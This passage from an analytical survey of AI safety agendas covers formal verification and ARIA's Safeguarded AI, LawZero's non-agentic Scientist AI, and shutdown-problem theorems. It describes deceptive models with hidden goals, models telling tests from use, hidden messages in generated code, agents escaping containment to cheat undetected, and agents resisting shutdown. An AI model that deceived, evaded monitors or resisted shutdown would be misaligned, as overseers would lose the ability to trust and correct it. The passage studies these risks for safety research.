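The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation only weakens it, because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation fails to account for. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the tightness of the bound to judge the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation in interpretability, presents this as a test for any account of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

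In this case, formal verification uses interpretability to save work, but the proof doesn't depend on the interpretability findings being correct. The proof also checks those findings on every input in the chosen set instead of on a sample of the model's behavior. Most checks on probes and sparse autoencoders don't have comparable coverage.

So far the method works only on a very small scale. Gross and colleagues studied networks that lacked some standard parts of a language model, and they could not shorten one part of the proof much. Their explanations also left many small errors that look like noise, and the proof has to cover the case where all of them push towards the wrong answer at once. This problem would probably get worse in larger networks. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead, but the result would no longer be a guarantee. "The largest number" is also easy to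 define, whereas a proof that a language model is not deceiving anyone would need a mathematical definition of deception, which brings back the specification problem.

Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a different approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated system studies a trained network, writes its algorithm out as ordinary code and proves the code correct. In what he calls a toy example, the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. If engineers then run the code instead of the network, the code doesn't have to describe the network accurately, because the proof covers the code they are using.

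This approach requires extracting a readable program for the whole skill. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a world model will often be simpler than such a program. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They say that only experience in each area will show which approach is easier.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

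In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that strong proofs about the physical world are unlikely any time soon. One of his examples is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk.

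Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed starting measurements, and a multi-year effort by Google to map about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He expects AI to help find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification. A human-level AI would only add more experts to problems that experts have already spent millions of hours on.

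He also questions whether people could use a proof once they had it. A customer given a flawless proof that a chatbot is safe would have no way to tell whether it describes the chatbot answering them over the internet. Someone would need to keep inspecting the company's computers and code, and AI companies may not agree to that.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that Dickson had attacked a more extreme proposal than the real one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests, for example, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating human bodies. The objection is fair, but the narrower proof also protects against less, because a machine that can't make anything on a list might still make an unlisted pathogen. Another commenter, an advocate of provable safety, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but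 expected both attackers and AI mathematicians to become much more powerful within a decade.

Nora Ammann, an author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. If the temperature is 20 degrees, a model that puts it below 50 is true, and may be all the proof needs. So designers don't have to know everything about the starting conditions or the environment, as long as the model allows for everything that might happen.

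Making a model broad enough to keep everyone safe can rule out most of what makes a system useful. If the pump's designers had allowed for patients who clear only 1 L/h, they would have had to run it below 6 mg per hour, and the patient with failing kidneys would have been safe. But suppose the drug works only above 1.5 mg/L. At 10 mg per hour, it worked for everyone in the original model, because even the patient who cleared the drug fastest reached almost 1.7 mg/L. At the lower rate, it would not work for anyone who clears more than about 4 L/h.

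A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that researchers can build models both this cautious and useful. Another asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. The second challenge seems harder to me because clearance is a single number with a range, and nobody knows how to write down the range of ways an AI might persuade someone.

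Ammann gives the example of a robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation good enough for it to beat most people at table tennis. But she acknowledges that the simulation has no certified limit on its error, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

She also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can establish that the chance of a failure is at most 1%. In a simple version from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, that lower bound is about 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. People have to estimate ε from past experience, but powerful AI is likely to create situations unlike any in the past. Dickson adds that even a 1% chance that a machine makes a dangerous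 pathogen is not very reassuring, and is less so if someone is trying to make that happen.

Engineers can reduce both problems by verifying only a short period at a time and watching for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann describes a design in which a capable controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to show that, after the next step or two, the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety.

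In the pump example, a sensor could play a similar role. If the patient with failing kidneys has 20 litres of fluid for the drug to spread through, the concentration passes 5 mg/L, which the model rules out, after about 14 hours. It reaches 6 mg/L after about 18 hours, so the hospital would have about four hours to stop the pump. The commenter who called cautious models risible said that such monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. I disagree, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can show that it is wrong. But monitoring works only if the warning comes before the harm. If the first sign of a problem is that an AI has sent someone's secrets to a stranger, the warning comes too late.

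### Software, where the surroundings follow rules

Restricting a system to a narrow domain makes all of this easier. Software is the best example, because a program's surroundings are already largely formal. Engineers write down what each processor instruction does and which requests the rest of the system may send to the program. HACMS, a research programme run by the American defence agency DARPA, showed that this can work. Its verified components, which included the small operating system core seL4, withstood long attempts by teams of attackers to break into real systems, including a helicopter.

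The world model here still contains assumptions about the machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems, whose proofs depended on the hardware being reliable, by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. But these false assumptions are about electronics rather than AI, and engineers can investigate them without trusting any AI model.

Specifications are also easier to get. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe translating old code into a safer programming language. The new program should do the same things as the old one without certain kinds of security hole, so the specification is mostly the old program, and nobody has to define harm. They warn that this is simple only in some cases, because the two programs may have very different structures.

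Many different programs can satisfy the same specification, so an untrusted AI that writes the code may still have some choice among them. It could use that choice to hide a message, a concern that Ammann lists among the common criticisms. A specification that forbids leaking data covers only the leaks its writers thought of.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent critic of guaranteed safe AI, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. Better software would make it harder for an AI to break into computers, but it would do little about an AI that people have deliberately put in charge of something.

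### ARIA's programme changes course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most direct attempt to build such systems. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast episode, puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

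In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI to do this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. He thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been chosen. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside into tools for modelling and proof.

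Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its updated plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and may later extend to energy, transport and medical devices. It is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan would have tested whether a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI safe to use in the physical world. The new plan mainly tests whether AI can help people build secure systems. Even some critics agree that the second aim is much more achievable, but achieving it would be weaker evidence that verification can replace alignment.

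AI systems have become good at proving statements that someone else has written. Ammann's reading list includes a 2025 paper in *Nature* on formal mathematical reasoning at the level of the mathematics olympiads. She mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, which might take a human engineer 2–17 weeks, although the code came without a proof. Large verified systems are still a goal in her plan. The effort of proving software correct has grown quickly with its size, and she expects AI to change this. In 2026 ARIA invited proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page for the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone can verify now. It later began reviewing applications quarterly and said that it might fund none in a given round.

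Developers usually check an AI's code with tests, but a model trained to pass them may learn to write code that works only on those tests. As Dalrymple points out, a proof checker is much harder to cheat because a proof has to cover every case. AI companies can therefore use proof checkers to train their own models, and a mainstream training method would then benefit from verification.

The change of plan also makes verification more dependent on mainstream methods. The 2024 paper had suggested training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know very little about the outside world and have few ways to seek power. A general-purpose model knows much more. This doesn't affect whether its proofs are valid, but it matters if the same model helps write the world model and the specification. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on these parts as AI takes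 over the proofs, and the programme is building tools to help people find hidden assumptions in them. She lists as an open question how much AI can help the programme, which depends on how aligned and reliable the models are and whether they will remain steerable until 2030.

### Why Dalrymple became less worried

Dalrymple, the agenda's best-known advocate, lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction to 5–8% in January 2026. According to Transformer, the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He explained his reasons in a written dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*.

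He was optimistic about AI in 2012 but became worried after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. He saw that a system could become a powerful strategist without any wisdom or moral sense. Language models changed his mind again, because they are pretrained on human writing before any training to pursue goals. He thinks this pretraining gives them a fairly good idea of what it means to be good, which later training can build on. In his view, present models may have flaws but are in "the right basin", meaning that further development, including AI improving AI, will probably make them better rather than worse. He still considers a risk of 5–8% unacceptable.

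His argument is partly ethical. He believes that independent minds tend to arrive at similar moral principles, such as compassion and avoiding coercion, so a more intelligent AI that starts in roughly the right place should move towards them. Someone who doubts this has less reason to share his optimism. The rest of his argument relies on evidence that comes largely from how models behave, and a model can understand what people value without acting on it. If evaluation awareness makes models look better than they are, that also weakens his case.

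He became less worried because he thinks mainstream methods are working better than he had expected, not because formal verification has succeeded or failed. That makes a fallback less urgent, but no less useful if he is wrong. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he has since left ARIA to work on his own alignment agenda, based on these moral ideas. So one of the people most committed to verification now relies on pretraining for much of his confidence. This matters to anyone who hoped to count his former agenda as a separate source of reassurance.

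### If mainstream methods failed

If developers discovered that their most capable models had been deceiving them, and that neither feedback training nor behavioral testing could fix it, a pump whose clearance range came from medical studies would be just as safe as before. So would a verified operating system, even if a deceptive model had written its proofs, provided that people had written or thoroughly audited its specification. A verified sandbox would be especially valuable, because models have already escaped from weaker ones and its protection wouldn't depend on the model's intentions.

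Proofs that rely on a learned definition of harm would lose most of their value, because the definition came from the same kind of training that had just failed. The same would be true of a world model that a language model had written and nobody had fully read. Developers might replace these parts by hand, but they probably used AI in the first place because the work was too large for people.

Verification would also slow down if developers no longer trusted their best models enough to use them freely. They could still let an untrusted model search for proofs in isolation, but would have to do more of the modelling and specification themselves. Finished proofs whose assumptions people had already checked would keep their value, which is a reason to verify critical software while AI models are still helpful rather than wait to see whether mainstream methods fail.

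## How would anyone confirm that a non-agentic AI is not an agent?

Formal verification is intended to make an AI safe to use whatever its goals are. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, so testers would have no hidden goal to miss. But someone would have to confirm that the trained network has no goals, and a network that concealed one might pass the same tests as one without goals.

### The design, and how much of it exists

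*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper treats agency as a combination of three properties that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent and still have no affordances. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but to have no preferences and no action open to it except giving a probability.

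The non-agentic AI's answers should approach the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and starting beliefs that favor theories with short descriptions. Like the Bayesian world models proposed for safety proofs, the system weighs many theories and averages their predictions instead of picking one. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, but under one a new drug is harmless and under the other it has a 20% chance of damaging the liver. An ordinary network may settle on the first theory and report almost no risk, but the posterior risk is 10%.

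Scientists could use such a system to suggest hypotheses and design experiments, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a non-agentic AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and a second model, the Explainer, generates further statements that might help settle whether it is. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, submits the questions, applies the guardrail and selects which answers to release.

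The training data would also differ from a chatbot's, because an automated process would turn most text into records of who said what. For example, one record would be that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write without learning to imitate them, because imitation might also teach it human drives such as self-preservation.

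Scientist AI is still a design. Neither LawZero's papers nor its research page describes a trained version, and the 2026 paper lists requirements for the process that rewrites the text but gives no finished method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the algorithms they planned to use had been tried only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are also providing C$300 million, partly for computing.

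The Predictor is meant to learn only from the rewritten data, not to start from an ordinary pretrained language model, although its designers suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment. The 2025 plan also included a short-term branch built on existing language models, so an early guardrail could start from much the same kind of model as a chatbot.

Even a Predictor trained from scratch would depend a good deal on mainstream methods. It could use the same kind of network, the same underlying text and as much computing power as a language model. Bengio and colleagues expect it to understand questions in plain language partly because today's language models do. If LawZero uses a language model to rewrite the text, which seems likely because there is so much of it, that model's mistakes about what counts as a fact could end up in the Predictor.

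### What the training objective can establish

People with access to the training code and data can check what training rewards, so part of the safety argument can be assessed without testing the network.

Training would reduce the Predictor's distance from the posterior on a fixed set of data. That distance is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, which leaves it no freedom to bias an answer towards an outcome it prefers. Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, a property its designers call consequence invariance. A chatbot trained on ratings, by contrast, gets a higher reward for pleasing the rater, which is an effect on the world.

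The rule also forbids the common practice of trying several versions of a model in use and keeping the one that does best, because this rewards consequences. LawZero could add an incident to the data for a later training run, but it could not choose between two finished Predictors by comparing their records in use.

A network might still acquire a goal that its training never rewarded. Training also stops long before the Predictor reaches the posterior, so the designers need an argument about imperfect Predictors. They group all possible Predictors by how far they are from the posterior. Some share of each group is dangerous, which means that using one of those Predictors, even behind its guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Let R be the largest such share in any group before training starts, and let C be the most that training could multiply the share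 within a group. They then prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. For R, the designers argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence.

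But without independence the share could be far larger, because a single false belief can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 believes that agreeing with a distressed person is always kind. That belief could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and R would then be at least one in 1,000. The designers accept that a systematic misunderstanding that happened to favor the harm would be dangerous. But they expect such misunderstandings to be rare, because a false belief should conflict with many other statements the Predictor has to keep consistent.

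The designers expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but training favors networks that predict well, and if some of these work by pursuing goals, training could favor them by accident. The designers acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Sampling untrained networks would help little in estimating R, since nearly all of them predict badly and the theorem concerns the rare ones that predict well.

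The theorem compares the trained Predictor with randomly initialized networks, among which dangerous ones should be rare. This reasoning about rarity would no longer apply if LawZero started training from a pretrained language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

The designers offer a simpler argument for readers who don't accept the estimate of C. With enough computing power, the Predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior, so if the posterior is safe to use, the Predictor eventually is too. They have not yet worked out how large the remaining error would be after a realistic amount of training.

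Checking the training code does not depend on mainstream methods and would still work if behavioral testing failed. But it shows only that the model was not explicitly trained to pursue a goal. Hubinger makes a similar argument when he says that pretraining alone produces predictors, and his confidence is based partly on how those models have behaved.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues defined a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. Even a classifier set to give one category double weight has a slight preference in this sense.

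The 2026 paper states the idea mathematically. In a simplified version of its example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor publishes a forecast of the chance of a step to the right, and that forecast becomes the true chance as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. The Predictor could forecast 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, which would steer the counter to +5 without any forecast being wrong.

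Consequence invariance rules this out. Left and right are mirror images here, so the Predictor must treat them alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step right at position 3, it must forecast a 75% chance of a step left at position −3, which moves the counter away from +5. However, a Predictor that always steered the counter back towards 0 would still pass, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The rule is also hard to apply to a finished network. A tester would need two futures that are exactly equivalent under the starting beliefs, and few real events come in such pairs. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, are not equivalent in this way. Bengio and colleagues therefore present the rule as a requirement for designing the training process and say it would be difficult to certify from behavior.

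*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as any system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To apply this to the Predictor, testers could ask for the same forecast twice, telling it once that the forecast will be published and once that nobody will see it. But an honest forecast may change too, because publishing a forecast can change the event. To know how much an honest forecast should change, the testers would need a forecaster they already trusted.

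*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. (MacDermott also worked on the 2025 Scientist AI proposal.) A system that repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which serves the goal, scores about 0.53 bits per choice if it takes that option 90% of the time, and zero if it takes it half the time. The measure works best when the observer knows which goals to consider and which choices to look at. A Predictor that skewed one answer in a million to serve a goal would score almost zero on average, even if that answer decided whether a dangerous action went ahead.

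*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it. It tests how well the model does each part of a task, estimates how well the model could do the whole task if it used all of those abilities, and compares that estimate with the model's actual performance. A low score would not show that the model has no goals, because a model pursuing an aim of its own could also get a low score.

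The definitions in these papers are not mainstream methods, but the measurements come from watching what a system does. A network that behaved differently when it recognized a test could distort all of these measurements.

### Testing the answers and reading the network

A Predictor would be easier to test than a chatbot in one respect, because its answers are probabilities that testers can compare with what happened. If it gives 1,000 events a 10% chance each, about 100 of them should occur. This mainstream test works well for events that are common and soon over, but much less well for the rare disasters that a guardrail is supposed to prevent.

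The designers suggest looking for goals by training many Predictors from different random starts and having people search for dangerous ones. A search that found none would not confirm the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though finding many would refute it.

The Predictor would keep no memory between questions, which would make a long deception harder because it couldn't recall earlier tests or wait for a signal spread over several conversations. A single question could still reveal that it was a test, and LawZero's own research suggests another possible clue. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the activations of ordinary language models while they read a passage, either by blanking some out or by adding random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often perfectly, and could learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes blank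 out activations during training and sometimes add noise while a model is in use, so a network might be able to distinguish training from use without any hint in the text, though the researchers raise this only as a possibility.

LawZero also expects the system to explain its answers. The Explainer generates statements that bear on a question, the Predictor estimates the probability of each, and those estimates contribute to the final answer. A hidden aim should then either appear among the statements or make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. This is a stronger check than reading a chatbot's chain of thought, because the stated reasons have to affect the answer. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might encode beliefs that can't be put into words, which would not appear in an explanation.

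Reading the activations directly raises the same difficulty of confirming what an interpretability tool has found, and a Predictor adds another. To predict people, it has to represent their goals, including those of swindlers. If a tool found a plan for deception in the network, that plan might only be part of an accurate model of a swindler. To check, researchers would have to change the part of the network that represents the plan and see whether forecasts unrelated to swindlers also changed. They would then be judging the tool's finding by the network's output again.

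Researchers could also plant a goal by rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, then check whether their methods find it. As with other planted faults, success would not show that the methods can find a goal that arose by accident.

### A guardrail that is wrong by a factor of 40

The Predictor could make dangerous errors even if it had no goals. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on combining Scientist AI with other protections, gives a software patch as an example of an action a guardrail might have to judge. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action it rates above a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. An AI agent proposes an unfamiliar kind of patch, and the guardrail approves it because it estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 2,000, when the true chance is 1 in 50. How could anyone detect this error?

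Using the patch probably wouldn't reveal any harm at first. Such patches do no harm 98% of the time, so engineers would have to install 35 of them to bring the chance of at least one failure above 50%. Learning this way is tolerable if the harm is a short outage, but not if it is permanent.

The guardrail's overall record might not reveal the error either. Suppose it has given each of 10,000 actions, including 100 of these patches, a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing harm. If every rating were right, about 5 actions would cause harm. Because of the error, the expected number is about 7, but an accurate guardrail would have a record at least that bad about a quarter of the time by chance. Looking at the patches separately would be much more informative, since about 2 of the 100 would cause harm when the ratings imply 0.05. But someone would have to think of grouping them separately.

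Whether anyone could catch the error in advance depends on its cause. The network may have missed something in its data. Suppose the data support two theories about the patch. One has 96% of the weight and puts the chance of harm at 1 in 2,000, while the other has 4% of the weight and puts it at 1 in 2. The posterior average is about 1 in 50, so a guardrail that matched the posterior would have blocked the patch. The Predictor got 1 in 2,000 because it left out the second theory. More computing could fix this. If the Explainer proposed theories in proportion to their weight, it would have about a one in three chance of proposing the second theory at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in a hundred. More attempts would not help if the Explainer had never learned to propose that theory.

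Alternatively, the data may contain no hint of the danger. The posterior is then 1 in 2,000, and the Predictor is working as designed. More computing would not change the answer, and an interpretability tool would find an honest estimate. The 2026 safety argument does not cover this case because it concerns goals that arise within the Predictor, excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth.

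A hidden goal could produce the same 1 in 2,000. One way to tell is to check whether the errors go in both directions, as honest errors should, or only one way, as a goal would push them. But a guardrail's record looks one-sided even if it has no hidden goal. When it rates a safe action as dangerous, it blocks the action, and nobody finds out that the action was safe. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one gets through will also tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underrates. To compare the two kinds of error fairly, auditors would have to test a sample of the blocked actions as well.

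In this case the best check is to run the patch on an accurate copy of the system. If engineers ran it 100 times, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. This check doesn't depend on why the guardrail was wrong, or on whether the Predictor is honest. *AI Safety* recommends backing up the Predictor with controls that are partly independent of it, and this would be one. But engineers would need about 3,000 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,000. That is practical for a patch but not for a message meant to persuade a government, because there is no copy of the government to test it on.

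Even if every rating is accurate, risk builds up over many actions, as it does over the steps of a safety proof. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing harm, has a 39% chance of causing harm at least once. Bengio and colleagues say developers would therefore have to check, or assume, that the whole sequence of approved actions is safe. They suggest a risk budget, with each approval using up part of it.

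### Agency that comes in through use

A system can steer events without any goal in its network if people act on its answers. Suppose the Predictor forecasts whether a bank will face a run. If it publishes a 5% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 80%, they panic and the chance is 80%. Both forecasts are accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which one it publishes, and that will affect whether the bank survives.

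In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong once someone publishes it. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead learns to answer questions of the form "how likely is a run if we publish the forecast q?" A forecast q is consistent if

q = the chance of a run, given that someone publishes q.

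Here both 5% and 80% satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places the problem in the scaffold rather than the Predictor, and proposes a tie-breaking method that leaves no discretion.

This is an improvement, because people can read a rule in code but not a preference in a network. But the system as a whole still influences whether there is a bank run, and the rule needs an acceptable definition of harm. "Lower risk of harm" is easy to apply to a bank run, but in an election it might mean choosing the forecast that helps one candidate. The 2025 proposal was for a guardrail to withhold such a forecast altogether.

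Someone could also build an agent around the Predictor by repeatedly asking it what a capable agent would do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The Predictor would only make predictions, but the loop would pursue a goal. According to the 2025 paper, users could do this deliberately or unintentionally. Proof that the network has no goals would not help, because the goal would come from the user.

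LawZero would keep agency visible by having separate, auditable code handle searches and other tool use, according to its press release on the safety argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A guardrail would also withhold risky answers. This design protects against accidents when people keep the guardrail in place, but it does much less against someone who has a copy of the Predictor and can remove the guardrail. For that threat, Bengio and colleagues turn to security measures, laws and international treaties.

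They also suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could check the first. This would help if a user had tricked the first copy or turned it into an agent, but it would not help with the patch, because a second copy trained on the same data would probably also rate the patch at 1 in 2,000. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and of several Predictors used together, to later work.

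### Would people settle for a predictor?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tool AIs into agents, for two reasons. The first is commercial, because a system that only advises has to wait for a person to act on the advice, so anyone in a hurry will let it act on its own. The second is that agents can become more intelligent, since a system that can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power learns faster than one that takes whatever data it is given.

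LawZero's answer to the second reason is that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and call other programs without turning the Predictor into an agent. Scientists can also use the Predictor's probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, without needing an agent. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, the 2026 paper requires developers to define its success as a better approximation of the posterior, not as events matching the forecast, so making events more predictable would not count as success. Nobody has shown that a system built this way would learn as fast as an agent.

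The commercial reason is harder to answer, and the 2025 paper opens by noting that the leading companies are already concentrating on agents. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, lists what some of those agents have since done, including escaping containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. LawZero doesn't depend on companies giving up agents, because it also offers Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Be Giant's November 2026 feature, *How to keep AI in check?*, presents it mainly in that role.

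But besides lacking goals, a guardrail must foresee what an agent's action would lead to, and Bengio and colleagues say that it therefore needs to be at least as capable as the agent. If Dung and Mai are right that a Scientist AI would lag behind ordinary models, the guardrail would be least reliable at judging a company's best agents. In the 2026 paper, LawZero argues that the Predictor could in principle do everything a language model does, given the same data and computing power, but LawZero has not yet tested this.

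## Can agent foundations be put to use without ordinary training methods?

Testers would struggle to show that a Predictor has no goals partly because researchers disagree about what having a goal means. Agent foundations tries to answer such questions mathematically. Its theorems don't depend on how companies train their models, so it looks like the most independent of the four agendas, but every way of getting from a theorem to an AI system relies on some assumption about training, testing or ability.

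### Two theorems

Some of the agenda's results are definitions. In 2015, Soares and colleagues defined an agent as "corrigible" if it tolerates people's attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair its safety measures, and keeps itself open to correction as it develops.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines an agent with an off button that people might press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what would happen afterwards. His First Theorem is that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutting down, and will reliably try to cause one if it has the opposite preference.

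In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the six conditions the proof needs, then questions how much follows from them. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is available. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C. It must favor a higher chance of a better outcome, and be indifferent when probability shifts between outcomes it ranks equally. It must plan by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. It must not mind tampering with the button in itself.

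To illustrate the theorem, suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press, and its expected value is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10%, and its expected value rises to 9.4. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

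A different kind of theorem concerns concepts. Two minds might predict the same events equally well but organize the world so differently that neither could translate its ideas into the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation must exist. A latent is something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone tosses one coin 500 times in the morning and 500 times in the afternoon, and a person and an AI learn to make the same predictions about the results. The person thinks in terms of the coin's kind, which anyone can work out from either session alone. The AI may use quite different latent variables, but suppose they fully explain the connection between the sessions, so that anyone who knows them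 learns nothing more about the afternoon's results from the morning's. Then the coin's kind must be a function of the AI's latent variables. Otherwise, someone who knew those variables could still be unsure of the kind, and the morning's results would settle it and change their forecast for the afternoon, contradicting the assumption.

The kind is only almost certain after 500 tosses, but the theorems hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further restrictions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

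### Training an agent not to care when it stops

The most direct use of theory is to take a property that a theorem shows to be safe and train an ordinary network to have it. Thornley's proposal is the most developed example. He reasons that designers can be sure an agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He chose to violate completeness, a condition of the Second Theorem. If an agent's preferences are complete, even a slight improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie, so the agent would almost never be neutral about shutdown.

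Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses an ice cream example to show that incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet prefer mint chocolate chip to mint. If each flavor had a single score, pistachio would have to score the same as both mint flavors, which is impossible because one of them scores higher than the other.

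He proposes that agents satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

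It would not be very reassuring if an agent tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. But in the real world an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. Its actions usually change only the probability of each length, and there Thornley's argument leads to a different kind of behavior. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality+. The agent does the best it can at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. If two options X and Y leave the same set of lengths possible, it chooses X whenever

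Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the value of X to the agent if it runs for length l, and the sum covers every possible length.

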